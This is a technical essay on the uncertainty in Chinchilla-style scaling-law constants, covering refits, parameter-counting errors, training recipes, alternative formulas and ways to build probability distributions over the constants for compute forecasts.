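The original paper contained signs of a problem with its third approach's intervals. The second approach's interval for a, 0.462 to 0.534, is 72 times as wide as the third approach's, 0.454 to 0.455, although the third approach used the same runs along with others. The exponents a and b must add up to one, but the upper ends of the third approach's intervals, 0.455 and 0.543, add up to only 0.998. The third approach's unrounded constants also give a = 0.2849/0.6241 = 0.4565, which is above its interval for a.

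A reader who accepted that interval would have had good reason to treat the constants as known. With the corrected standard error, a could easily be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.55.

### How many tokens per parameter?

The refit also removed a contradiction in the 2022 paper. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their first two approaches, but their fitted formula implies a much higher optimal ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the original formula gives about 70 tokens per parameter, while their refit gives about 20.

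Both numbers depend on the compute budget. The frontier formulas give a best ratio of

D_opt/N_opt = G⁻²·(C/6)^(b − a)

b − a is 0.087 with the original constants, so the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, but it is −0.025 with the refitted ones, so the ratio falls slowly. At 10²⁰ FLOP, in the middle of the fitted runs, the ratios are close, at 28 with the original constants and 23 with the refitted ones. They are 59 and 18 at Gopher's budget, and 93 and 16 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

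Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their third approach predicted smaller optimal models at large compute budgets. They attributed this to a real bend in the frontier, which the fit would capture because the Huber loss gives less weight to the small runs. Besiroglu and colleagues think the disagreement arose because the optimiser stopped too early, since the same formula agrees with the other two approaches when the optimiser runs to the end. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the bend directly in their lowest-loss runs, but it isn't needed to explain the ratio of 70 tokens per parameter.

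For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their refit. They argue that a tighter estimate would save a meaningful share of the compute in a run that size, and their constants support this. If the true optimum is 16 tokens per parameter, a developer who trains with 4 needs about 19% more compute to reach the same loss, and one who trains with 40 needs about 8% more. The extra compute is expensive in a large run, but 19% is less than a tenth of an order of magnitude, which is small in a forecast that spans many of them.

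### Was the replication itself right?

Eleven days after the announcement, the blog Shape of Code published a check of the data extraction, *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024). Its author read the data points directly from the PDF instead of from a converted copy. The compute values matched the replicators' to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The author traced the difference to the code that locates the axis labels, which adds an estimate of half a character's height. A refit with altered sizes gave E = 1.80, α = 0.33 and β = 0.37, all within one standard error of the replication. Its estimate of A was 549 from a single fit but 370 in the table of bootstrapped errors, so A is hard to estimate precisely.

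The blog's author had assumed that a dashed line in the figure marked exactly 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu replied that the line was more likely at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, judging by Gopher's published compute. After checking the neighbouring panel, the author accepted 39.554 billion and said this small shift was enough to produce the 10% difference.

The replicators' coordinates give the same number. Their marks for 100 billion, 10 billion, 1 billion and 100 million parameters are evenly spaced, 97.418 units apart, as they should be on a logarithmic axis. The dashed line is 39.241 units below the top mark, which puts it at 10^(11 − 39.241/97.418), or 39.55 billion. So most of the error seems to have been in the correction. The post still lists its "corrected" constants, but they are more useful as a test of what happens if the model sizes are off by up to 10%. Errors of that size have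 little effect, moving γ from 0.178 to about 0.174.

Leaving out the five odd runs matters more. When Besiroglu and colleagues put them back, E rises to 1.89, β rises to 0.452, and B becomes 12,530, with a standard error five times that value. They say that their main conclusions survive. The conclusion that the original constants fit badly does, but the implications for the best split are less clear. Their table gives a as 0.512 for this fit, but the exponents printed next to it give 0.452/(0.345 + 0.452) = 0.567. They also call 25.6 tokens per parameter optimal without naming a compute budget, and the printed constants imply about 6 at Gopher's budget.

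Dropping these runs is a judgment call that moves E by 0.07, more than twice the main fit's reported standard error. There is a reasonable case for dropping them, since nobody would deliberately train a large model on less than half a token per parameter, and a forecast only needs the formula to work along the compute-optimal frontier.

### Three ways to count parameters

Schaeffer and colleagues found three readings of the parameter counts because of a problem in the original data. The 2022 paper lists the size of each of its 50 model architectures and the dimensions needed to calculate it. The standard calculation disagrees with the listed size for all 50, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Counting five weight matrices in each attention layer instead of four reproduces the listed size for 44 of them, and the largest remaining error is 8.7%.

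They refitted the law to each of the three sets of sizes with the replicators' code and found no significant difference in any of the five constants. The algebra shows why. If every size is wrong by the same factor c, then

A/N^α = (A·c^α)/(cN)^α

and a different A absorbs the whole error, while α, β and E stay as they were. Only an error that changes with model size can affect α. In this case, the gap between the listed and standard sizes grows from about 5% for the smallest model to about 8% for the largest, which is enough to change α by roughly half a percent.

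Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the sizes on purpose, in four ways, to see how much error the results could take:

- **Multiplying every size by a constant**, from a thousandth to a thousand. A changes and the exponents hardly do. The best number of tokens per parameter shifts up or down but stays constant as compute grows.
- **Adding a constant to every size**, or subtracting one, of up to about 40 million parameters. This bends the curve, because 40 million is a lot for a small model and nothing for a large one. Between the largest subtraction and the largest addition, α goes from 0.199 to 0.481 and E from 1.565 to 1.897.
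- **Stretching or squeezing the range of sizes**, by raising each model's size relative to the average to a power s. The fitted α is then almost exactly 0.35/s. E, B and β show no trend.
- **Adding random noise to each size.** This mainly widens the error bars. With extreme noise, the fit can barely identify A and α at all.

They conclude that developers can still rely on Hoffmann and colleagues' advice about splitting compute, and for that purpose the conclusion seems right. The harshest distortions are far bigger than any plausible mistake. Subtracting 40 million parameters, for example, leaves the smallest model with only 2 million of its 42 million. But a constant offset from counting parameters differently is a realistic error, and it shifts α and E together, which are the values a forecast depends on.

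### What a forecast needs from the fit

The finding that parameters and tokens should scale almost equally is well supported, because the main refit agrees with the first two approaches and recounting the model sizes hardly changes the result. The exponent a also depends only on the ratio of α to β, so an error that changes both by the same proportion does not affect it.

A forecast gets no such help. The next table compares the losses that the original and refitted constants predict for compute-optimal training.

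| Training compute (FLOP) | Total loss, original | Total loss, refit | Reducible loss, original | Reducible loss, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 1.92 | 1.97 | 0.225 | 0.157 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.79 | 1.88 | 0.101 | 0.063 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.72 | 1.83 | 0.024 | 0.012 |

At 10²⁰ FLOP the two laws predict the same total loss. Ten times more compute would lower it by 0.26 nats under the original constants and by 0.25 under the refit. The runs show how high the loss is and how fast it is falling, and both laws get these about right. The runs show much less clearly how much of the remaining loss more compute can remove and how much is permanent (E). A higher E with a steeper γ fits almost as well as a lower E with a shallower one, and the two fits give clearly different predictions only far beyond the data, in the range being forecast.

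If a forecast sets its target in total loss, the choice between the original constants and the refit can determine whether the target is reachable. A loss of 1.80 nats takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the original constants. Under the refit, that loss is below E, so no amount of compute would reach it. The Direct Approach avoids this problem because its target is a distance above E.

The fits in this section give quite different values for γ. The last column shows 1/γ, the number of orders of magnitude of extra compute needed to cut the reducible loss to a tenth. The last two rows assume β = 0.366, since β showed no trend in that test.

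| Fit | E | γ | Orders of magnitude for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.155 | 6.5 |
| Refit to 240 runs | 1.82 | 0.178 | 5.6 |
| Refit with the five odd runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | 5.1 |
| Shape of Code's altered sizes | 1.80 | 0.174 | 5.7 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, largest subtraction | 1.57 | 0.129 | 7.8 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, largest addition | 1.90 | 0.208 | 4.8 |

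Besiroglu and colleagues don't report a standard error for γ, but it would be about 0.007 if the errors in α and β were independent. The optimiser bug moved γ by more than three times that amount, and putting back five runs out of 245 moves it by about two and a half times that amount. The bootstrap captures only sampling uncertainty. The analysts' choices and code mattered more here, so a forecaster who used only the bootstrapped errors would be overconfident.

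Theory doesn't narrow the estimates much either. Hoffmann and colleagues sketch an argument, based on simpler settings, that both exponents would be about 1/2, which would make γ about 0.25, but every fit above gives a lower value.

More measurements at large scale would help. At Gopher's budget, the original and refitted laws differ by more than 0.05 nats, an easily detectable gap. But Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs of that size, Gopher and Chinchilla, and none between those and the small models. Chinchilla's loss isn't a clean test of which law is right, because the team had also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mix of training text.

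## How far do the constants change with data, architecture, training method and formula?

The refits discussed so far all use DeepMind's runs, so they can't show how much the constants would change with different training text, another model design or a better training method. The models in a forecast will differ from DeepMind's 2022 models in all three respects.

### The training method

Porian and colleagues started from Kaplan and colleagues' training recipe and corrected it step by step until they reached Hoffmann and colleagues' result. They did over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and two web-text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. The table gives their exponent for parameters, a, with 95% intervals, and the best model size that the RefinedWeb fit predicts for Chinchilla's compute.

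| Training recipe | a on RefinedWeb | a on OpenWebText2 | Predicted best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' recipe | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 (0.82–0.90) | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's compute added | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 (0.66–0.72) | 787 billion |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 (0.57–0.63) | 292 billion |
| Learning-rate decay added | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 (0.54–0.61) | 183 billion |
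| Tuned optimiser, without decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) | 77 billion |

The exponent in the top row is higher than the 0.73 usually cited from Kaplan and colleagues because they adjusted that figure for the effect of batch size. Their raw exponent was 0.88.

Kaplan and colleagues ignored the compute used by a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a probability for each token. This understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, which changed the slope of the fit. Their warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training by then, so they had to train on more text than would otherwise have been best. This inflated the estimate of the best token count at small budgets, so the best token count seemed to grow more slowly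 with compute than it does, and the best model size faster.

Small models also got too few updates, because with batches of about half a million tokens, a whole run might contain only a few hundred. Porian and colleagues therefore tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one of the optimiser's smoothing settings for each model size. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that learning-rate decay explained the gap, but adding decay only lowered the exponent a from 0.60 to 0.57, and the tuned runs reached 0.50 without it.

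All five RefinedWeb fits have an R² of at least 0.993, yet none of the first four intervals contains the final estimate. Kaplan and colleagues' recipe would have produced a close straight-line fit, a narrow interval and a recommended model about 40 times too large. These particular errors should shrink in bigger runs, where the last layer is a tiny share of the compute and the warmup a tiny share of the training, but forecasters extrapolate from small runs, where the errors are large.

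The exponent a is also a poor predictor of the lowest loss at each level of compute. Kaplan and colleagues' recipe gives an a of 0.84 and the fully tuned recipe gives 0.50, yet their curves of loss against compute are almost the same. Kaplan and colleagues' recipe overstates the achievable loss and understates the compute, and the two errors nearly cancel, perhaps by coincidence.

By contrast, the tuned runs give a value of *a* close to Hoffmann and colleagues' but a much lower frontier exponent. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to their best losses, then repeated the fit with one and two extra points from lower compute levels.

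| Points in the fit | E | γ | Compute for a reducible loss of 0.1 nats | Compute for a total loss of 2.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 2.01 | 0.106 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10³⁰ FLOP |
| One more | 1.78 | 0.096 | 10³¹ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Two more | 1.68 | 0.092 | 10³² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The values in the last two columns are calculated from the printed constants and rounded to the nearest power of ten. Adding two points raises one compute requirement by a factor of more than 100 and lowers the other by a factor of more than 10,000. With the original Hoffmann constants, reaching a reducible loss of 0.1 nats takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

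This doesn't mean that a forecaster should adopt γ = 0.1, because the largest budget in these fits is below 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the tuned runs kept the learning rate constant. Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay helps more as compute grows and seems to make the loss fall faster, so a law for well-trained large models would probably be steeper. They also trained one model with about three times the compute of the largest fitted run. Its loss was close to the predicted trend, but that is too small an extrapolation to show which of the three fits to use at much larger scales.

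### Other data and other architectures

Most later studies report only a, because they use Hoffmann and colleagues' second approach, which can't give γ. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this approach with eight compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and got a = 0.524, according to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023). On OpenWebText2 it got 0.578, which it attributed to the higher quality of that text. If DeepSeek is right, a larger share of extra compute should go to parameters when the data are better.

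Porian and colleagues got only 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text. OpenWebText2 has roughly 30 billion tokens, and a run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter needs about 32 billion, so repetition is likely if DeepSeek used its full range of budgets. But *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) also ties the exponents to data quality. Its chemistry models have α greater than β, so a is below 0.5. The proposed explanation is that real datasets are redundant, unbalanced and full of gaps.

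In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers of the same design on text of varying complexity: sequences generated from word-pair frequencies, the output of small language models, and real web text. The exponent for model size, α, averaged 0.98 on the word-pair sequences, 0.55 on the output of a one-layer model, and 0.50 on both the output of a two-layer model and real text. The exponent for data varied much less, from 0.41 to 0.55. So at least in small models, α depends heavily on what the model is learning.

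The exponents depend on the model too. Barkeshli and colleagues found preliminary evidence that α rises from about 0.35 to 0.50 under maximal update parameterization, which adjusts a network's initial weights and learning rates to its width. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Pearce and Song found that merely counting the embedding parameters raises α from 0.135 to 0.366.

The next table adds results for audio and other media from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and for cell biology from *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026). Where a study gives α and β or their ratio, a and γ follow from the frontier formulas. Brackets show 95% intervals, and a dash means the cited figures don't determine γ.

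| Data and model | Source | a | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb, tuned optimiser | Porian and colleagues | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.092 to 0.106 |
| OpenWebText2, tuned optimiser | Porian and colleagues | 0.518 (0.49–0.54) | – |
| OpenWebText2 | DeepSeek, cited by Porian and colleagues | 0.578 | – |
| DeepSeek's main dataset | *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* | 0.524 | – |
| Text for Meta's Llama 3 | Czech and colleagues | 0.463 | – |
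| Web text, two-layer transformers | Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Audio and text (SODA) | Czech and colleagues | 0.61 | – |
| Several media, sparse model (Sparse-NMM) | Czech and colleagues | 0.66 | – |
| Single-cell biology | *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* | 0.41 | 0.33 |

On text, a stays between 0.46 and 0.58, so the advice to grow parameters and data at similar rates holds up well. The few values of γ vary far more. A tenfold cut in reducible loss takes 3 orders of magnitude of compute at γ = 0.33, 4.7 at 0.21 and nearly 11 at 0.092. The Hoffmann fits give 6.5 and 5.6. The 0.33 comes from biology, from a grid of only 22 combinations of model and data size, and nobody would forecast research ability from it directly. The text values alone run from 0.09 to 0.21, a range many times wider than the standard error of about 0.007 from resampling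 the Hoffmann runs. Part of that range comes from small models and imperfect training, so it overstates the uncertainty about a well-trained large model, though it is unclear by how much.

### Choices made in fitting

After the training runs finish, a researcher still has to decide which runs to include, how to count parameters and how to search for the best constants. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 describe their curve-fitting method, and only 19 come with analysis code. Most of the papers that report the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 include models above 2 billion parameters.

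Li and colleagues then varied these decisions, using the reconstructed Hoffmann data, Porian and colleagues' runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters above 10²² FLOP was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. The estimate therefore depends partly on which ratios the researcher chose to test. It also changed greatly when they dropped the models above about 100 million parameters, or when they used one learning rate for every model instead of finding the best rate for each. Other choices were harmless. For example, calculating compute as 6ND instead of counting each operation made no visible difference.

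The fitting program's starting point can also affect the result. On the reconstructed Hoffmann data, a search that began at the published constants ended close to them, but a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. On Li and colleagues' own models, the full search produced the law furthest from Hoffmann and colleagues'. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of many local minima, which are sets of constants that no small change improves but that aren't the best overall.

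Czech and colleagues think that researchers can keep the search's starting point from affecting the result. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so a simple calculation finds the best values of all three. The computer then has to search only over α and β, and can check a dense grid of values for them. A researcher would still have to choose which runs to fit.

They also found a bias in Hoffmann and colleagues' second approach. The true curve of loss against model size is lopsided whenever α and β differ, so the fitted parabola's lowest point is slightly off. Poorly centred experiments make the error worse. For Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the second approach gives a token count about 60% higher than a fit of the full formula to the same data. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million. A forecaster can ignore this,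 because 6.5% is 0.03 orders of magnitude.

Li and colleagues' experiments are harder to convert into a forecast error because they report the best ratio of tokens to parameters, not γ. They do show that published intervals are too narrow, because those intervals are normally calculated with all of these decisions held fixed.

### Is the formula right?

Barkeshli and colleagues compared the Hoffmann law with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts each loss from nearby runs. Neither method assumes a particular formula. On the reconstructed Hoffmann data, these two methods had a little over half the Hoffmann law's squared error on runs left out of the fit. Barkeshli and colleagues also report a gap of 30 to 40 times, apparently from the small transformers they trained themselves, though they don't name the dataset beside that figure. The gap of nearly two times on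 the Hoffmann data is the relevant one for the Hoffmann constants.

Fitting the existing data better doesn't make these methods better for forecasting, because a neural network with no built-in power law has no sound basis for predicting the loss at a billion times the compute. Barkeshli and colleagues used their network only to interpolate between existing runs, then fitted a power law to the lowest losses. On the Hoffmann data this gives γ = 0.16, compared with 0.178 for the full formula on the same runs. The change is about as large as the effect of the 2022 optimiser bug, and it comes only from dropping the assumption that the penalties for limited model size and limited data add.

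They also fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size. The formula uses the same β for all sizes, but their estimates mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Some of this variation is noise, since each curve is fitted to few runs. They also found that the constants depend on the range of runs included in the fit, and their bootstrap intervals don't account for this dependence.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the addition directly. If the two penalties simply add, extra data must lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. They estimated the interaction from Farseer, a public set of 404 combinations of model and data size, and found that extra data generally helps a larger model more. Their proposed formula adds one constant, k:

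L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This formula is the same as the Hoffmann law when k = 1 and produces the interaction they observed when k is below 1. They fitted it, the Hoffmann law and a more complicated formula from the Farseer study to smaller runs, then used each one to predict the loss of runs with both larger models and more data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

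| Runs used for fitting | Hoffmann law | Farseer formula | Videau and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, full grid | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Farseer, cheap runs only | 9.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Their own runs, full grid | 5.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Their own runs, cheap runs only | 14.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 |

An error of 5% is large for a forecast, because on a total loss of 2 nats it amounts to 0.1 nats, nearly half the reducible loss that the original Hoffmann constants predict at Gopher's budget. But Videau and colleagues designed the winning formula, and on the full Farseer grid it barely beats the Hoffmann law. The test on their own runs used only three models, with about ten times the compute of their largest grid run, while a forecast may extrapolate nine orders of magnitude.

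The new formula does not change the shape of the frontier. For a fixed amount of compute, minimising the bracket also minimises the bracket raised to the power k, so the algebra for the Hoffmann law still applies inside it. The result is again a single power law,

L − E = K^k·(C/6)^(−kγ)

where K and γ come from the new formula's A, B, α and β in the usual way. A forecaster can therefore keep the same method with different numbers. The interaction matters because the Hoffmann law tries to fit very unbalanced runs that it can't describe well, and this distorts the constants used for balanced ones. Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters end up 100-fold apart at the compute of the largest current models.

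### Are the exponents universal?

Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that theory fixes the exponents. If so, much of this variation would be measurement error. On their account, the loss from incomplete training is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The loss from limited width is inversely proportional to width because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The loss from limited depth is inversely proportional to depth because the layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

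Doubling both width and depth gives a model eight times the parameters and halves the loss due to its size, so that loss falls as N^(−1/3). With ordinary one-pass training, the amount of data is roughly proportional to training time, so β is also 1/3. The frontier exponent is then

γ = (1/3 × 1/3)/(1/3 + 1/3) = 1/6 ≈ 0.167

That is between the original Hoffmann value, 0.155, and the refitted one, 0.178. Only the coefficients would depend on the data and the architecture.

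Liu and Gore support this with the Hoffmann data, Farseer and the public Pythia models. When they let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. Videau and colleagues' measurements on Farseer also imply exponents of about 0.3 for both parameters and data. These sets of runs are larger and more carefully trained than the small experiments, so they deserve more weight.

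Still, most of Liu and Gore's fits fix the exponents in advance and show that the data are compatible with them, which is a weaker test than estimating them freely. Liu and Gore also leave out runs with too little training, and they call their evidence on width and depth in the Pythia models less conclusive. Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments count against a strong version of the claim, since the exponent for model size halved when only the text changed. But those experiments may fall outside Liu and Gore's theory, which covers text where a few continuations are much likelier than the rest, because sequences generated from word pairs are much less predictable. Porian and colleagues' value of about 0.1 is also well below 1/6, though their constant learning rate may account for some of the difference.

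Liu and Gore mention another theory, which derives a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 from the statistics of language. These values match the early part of training, and they suggest that the 1/3 law applies later, once a model's predictions become confident. If the exponent changes once within the observed range, it could change again beyond it. Liu and Gore also expect there to be other universality classes with different exponents.

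Fixed exponents would make a forecast much less uncertain, but some uncertainty would remain. With γ = 1/6, the compute requirement is proportional to K⁶, so a 20% error in K changes it by a factor of three. Unlike the effect of an error in γ, this factor doesn't depend on how distant the target is.

### From internet text to research

The scaling laws for text above come mostly from models trained on web text, but a forecast of transformative AI depends on them holding for scientific work, at a scale where suitable text may run out. A compute-optimal run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use about 1.5 quadrillion tokens under the refitted Hoffmann constants and nearly 6 quadrillion under the original ones, compared with 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla.

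*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) points out that the classical laws assume a single pass over fresh data, and proposes a law that also covers limited data. Under this law, as a model repeats its text, the predicted loss approaches a floor set by the model's size and the amount of unique text. A forecaster who uses the Hoffmann law at 10³⁰ FLOP omits this floor. Liu and Gore are more optimistic that developers could make further progress by reusing text. They think that the number of training steps limits the loss more than the supply of new text does, provided the text is good and varied enough.

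Earlier training can also change how a model scales on a new subject. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) tested this in particle physics. Models trained from scratch did best when parameters and data grew at similar rates, but models pretrained on a broader mix of simulated collisions did best when data grew much faster than parameters. The scaling law for a general model that later specialises in science might therefore have different exponents from the law for either training stage alone.

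The link between loss and performance is also uncertain. Porian and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, since most abilities don't appear in models as small as theirs and predicting them from small models remains an open problem. Models could be fine-tuned on each task first, but this may break the clean trends seen in pretraining.

Li and colleagues' survey has mixed evidence on whether loss and task performance scale together. Meta's Llama 3 team found a power-law relation between loss and performance on a separate task. But Neumann and Gros could fit a power law only to Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, and not to test loss. The choice of score also matters, because progress can look sudden under a measure that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer and smooth under one that does.

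Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task instead of a close match to human text. This can make a model better at research without lowering its loss on human text. The Hoffmann law has no term for this training, and none of the fits above measures how quickly it improves a model. A forecaster who expects much of a model's research ability to come from reinforcement learning would need a separate scaling law for it, with its own constants.

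## How can a probability distribution over the constants be built?

A forecaster who replaces fixed constants with a distribution has to decide how much of the uncertainty in them to include. The narrowest distributions cover only the noise in one set of training runs. Wider ones also allow for the constants being different with another dataset or formula, but they depend more on the forecaster's judgement.

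### Independent normal distributions

The quickest method is to put a separate normal distribution around each published constant, as Epoch AI did for A, B, α and β in its interactive model. The forecaster chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each constant, then samples sets of constants from these distributions. The method doesn't need data from the training runs, so the sampled sets may be inconsistent with those runs.

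Suppose a draw lowers α from 0.34 to 0.29, which is one standard deviation in the interactive model, and leaves A at 406.4. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the size penalty was

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.08 nats

and is now

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.29 ≈ 0.29 nats

That raises Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.92 to 2.13. The sampled law conflicts even more with the observed losses of the smaller models that Hoffmann and colleagues used in their fit. At one billion parameters the penalty rises from 0.35 to 1.00 nats, although Besiroglu and colleagues could read the losses of those runs to within about 0.01. A lower E can't correct both errors, because one is 0.21 nats and the other is 0.64.

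An α of 0.29 isn't impossible in itself, but A has to change with it. To keep the penalty the same at some size N₀ in the middle of the data, the forecaster needs

new A = old A × N₀^(new α − old α)

With N₀ at one billion, A falls from 406 to 144. The penalty stays at 0.35 nats at one billion parameters and rises only from 0.08 to 0.10 at 70 billion, so this law would be hard to distinguish from the original using the runs. But the interactive model's standard deviation for A is 25, which puts 144 about ten standard deviations below 406, and the model would almost never sample it. B and β are linked in the same way as A and α.

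A forecaster who has no access to the runs can still avoid most of this problem by rewriting the size penalty:

A/N^α = P·(N₀/N)^α, with P = A/N₀^α

P, the penalty at the reference size, depends much less on α than A does, so drawing P and α separately introduces much less error than drawing A and α separately.

The widths of the interactive model's distributions are also hard to justify as sampling uncertainty. The table compares them with the standard errors from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

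| Constant | Standard deviation in the interactive model | Standard error of the refit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 125 | 0.2 |
| B | 25 | 1,293 | 0.02 |
| α | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 |

The distributions are too narrow for the coefficients, by factors of 5 and 50, and too wide for the exponents. Using independent normal distributions with the replicators' standard errors wouldn't help. B would then be 2,085 ± 1,293, so about 5% of its draws would be negative, which would mean that more training data makes a model worse.

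The wide distributions for the exponents are defensible because they may stand in for structural uncertainty. Standard deviations of 0.05 in α and β give the frontier exponent γ a standard deviation of about 0.018, compared with 0.007 from sampling alone. Studies of text models have found values of γ from 0.09 to 0.21, so 0.018 looks modest for a forecaster who wants to allow for a different dataset or training method.

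But this doesn't justify the narrow coefficients. If scientific text follows a different law from web text, then A and B are uncertain as well, by much more than 25. If it follows the same law, the draws have to agree with Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, and most of the draws don't.

### Bootstrap draws

Besiroglu and colleagues refit the formula 4,000 times, estimating all five constants together each time, so the constants within each set are consistent with each other. A forecaster should therefore draw whole sets and never combine the α from one with the A from another. The method requires data from the individual training runs, a formula and a fitting procedure.

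Besiroglu and colleagues summarised their refits as a covariance matrix for α, β and the logarithms of A, B and E. A forecaster could draw from a joint normal distribution with that matrix instead of storing every refit. Using logarithms keeps A, B and E positive, but a normal distribution would lose any skew in the refits.

The replicators tested the original constants jointly and got a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸, but that result depends heavily on these correlations. If the errors in the five constants were independent, the gaps between the original fit and the refit, measured in standard errors and then squared, would add up to about 35. Chance would produce a total that large about once in 700,000 tries.

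The bootstrap leaves out errors that all the refits share, such as errors from the formula or from the choice of which runs to drop. That choice affects the width of the distribution as well as its centre. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five outlying runs back, the standard error of α stayed at about 0.02, but that of β rose from 0.02 to 0.054, slightly more than the 0.05 in the interactive model.

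Fixing a constant that should vary also makes the result too narrow. Zhao and Ren show a 90% band for extrapolated loss with the floor, E, held fixed. They note that estimating E adds uncertainty, which is tied to the uncertainty in the other constants.

Shared errors can be large even over short extrapolations. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) fitted several formulas to published sets of training runs, excluding roughly the top 10% of runs by compute. They refitted each formula to 200 bootstrap samples and measured each refit's error on the excluded runs. On the reconstructed Hoffmann data, the Hoffmann law's typical error was 2.3% of the loss, and 95% of refits had errors between 1.6% and 2.7%. On a set of Porian and colleagues' runs, trained in Kaplan and colleagues' style, the typical error was 9.8%, and 95% of refits had errors between 7.1% and 12.5%.

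Almost none of the refits on Porian and colleagues' runs came close to the held-out losses. At least some should have if sampling noise were the main problem. The refits therefore probably miss in the same direction, and the spread between them wouldn't reveal that error.

Bryant and Liu propose using conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty of a fitted formula. The basic method sets the width of an interval from the formula's errors on runs it wasn't fitted to, so the interval includes errors that every refit shares. The usual guarantee requires future runs to resemble the ones that set the width, and a run with a billion times more compute may not.

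### A Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian forecaster states a prior distribution over the constants before looking at the runs, then updates it:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the observed losses under a given set of constants. Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the Huber loss, which isn't a probability. Besiroglu and colleagues convert it into a likelihood by giving each error x a probability density proportional to exp(−Huber(x/σ)), where σ is a noise level estimated along with the constants. Minimising a Huber loss then amounts to maximising a likelihood. They used this only to compare fits, but a forecaster could combine it with a prior and draw complete sets of constants from the posterior. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of possible constants in proportion to its posterior probability.

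The prior is a way to bring in evidence from outside the runs. Liu and Gore's theory, for example, puts both exponents at 1/3. Suppose a forecaster gives β a normal prior centred there with a standard deviation of 0.02. The refit's estimate is 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02, so the posterior mean is halfway between, at 0.350, with a standard deviation of 0.014. A more sceptical forecaster with a prior standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.361 ± 0.019. (This ignores the correlations with the other constants, which a full calculation would keep.)

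Fixing both exponents at exactly 1/3 amounts to a prior with no width, and even then the coefficients would need a distribution.

Every posterior assumes that its formula is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, tested what happens when the formula is wrong. They gave each method the early part of a performance curve and used it to predict a distribution over the rest. The scores below are the average logarithm of the probability density that each method assigned to the actual results, so higher is better. The last column shows MCMC with a power law plus a floor, the same shape as the Hoffmann frontier.

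| Curves | Lee and colleagues' network | Best MCMC result | MCMC, power law plus floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72 curves) | 3.33 | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Language tasks (44) | 2.77 | 2.53 | 1.64 |
| Language models from the ColPret collection (192) | 2.79 | 2.73 | 1.84 |
| Double descent (16) | 2.57 | 1.25 | −10.84 |

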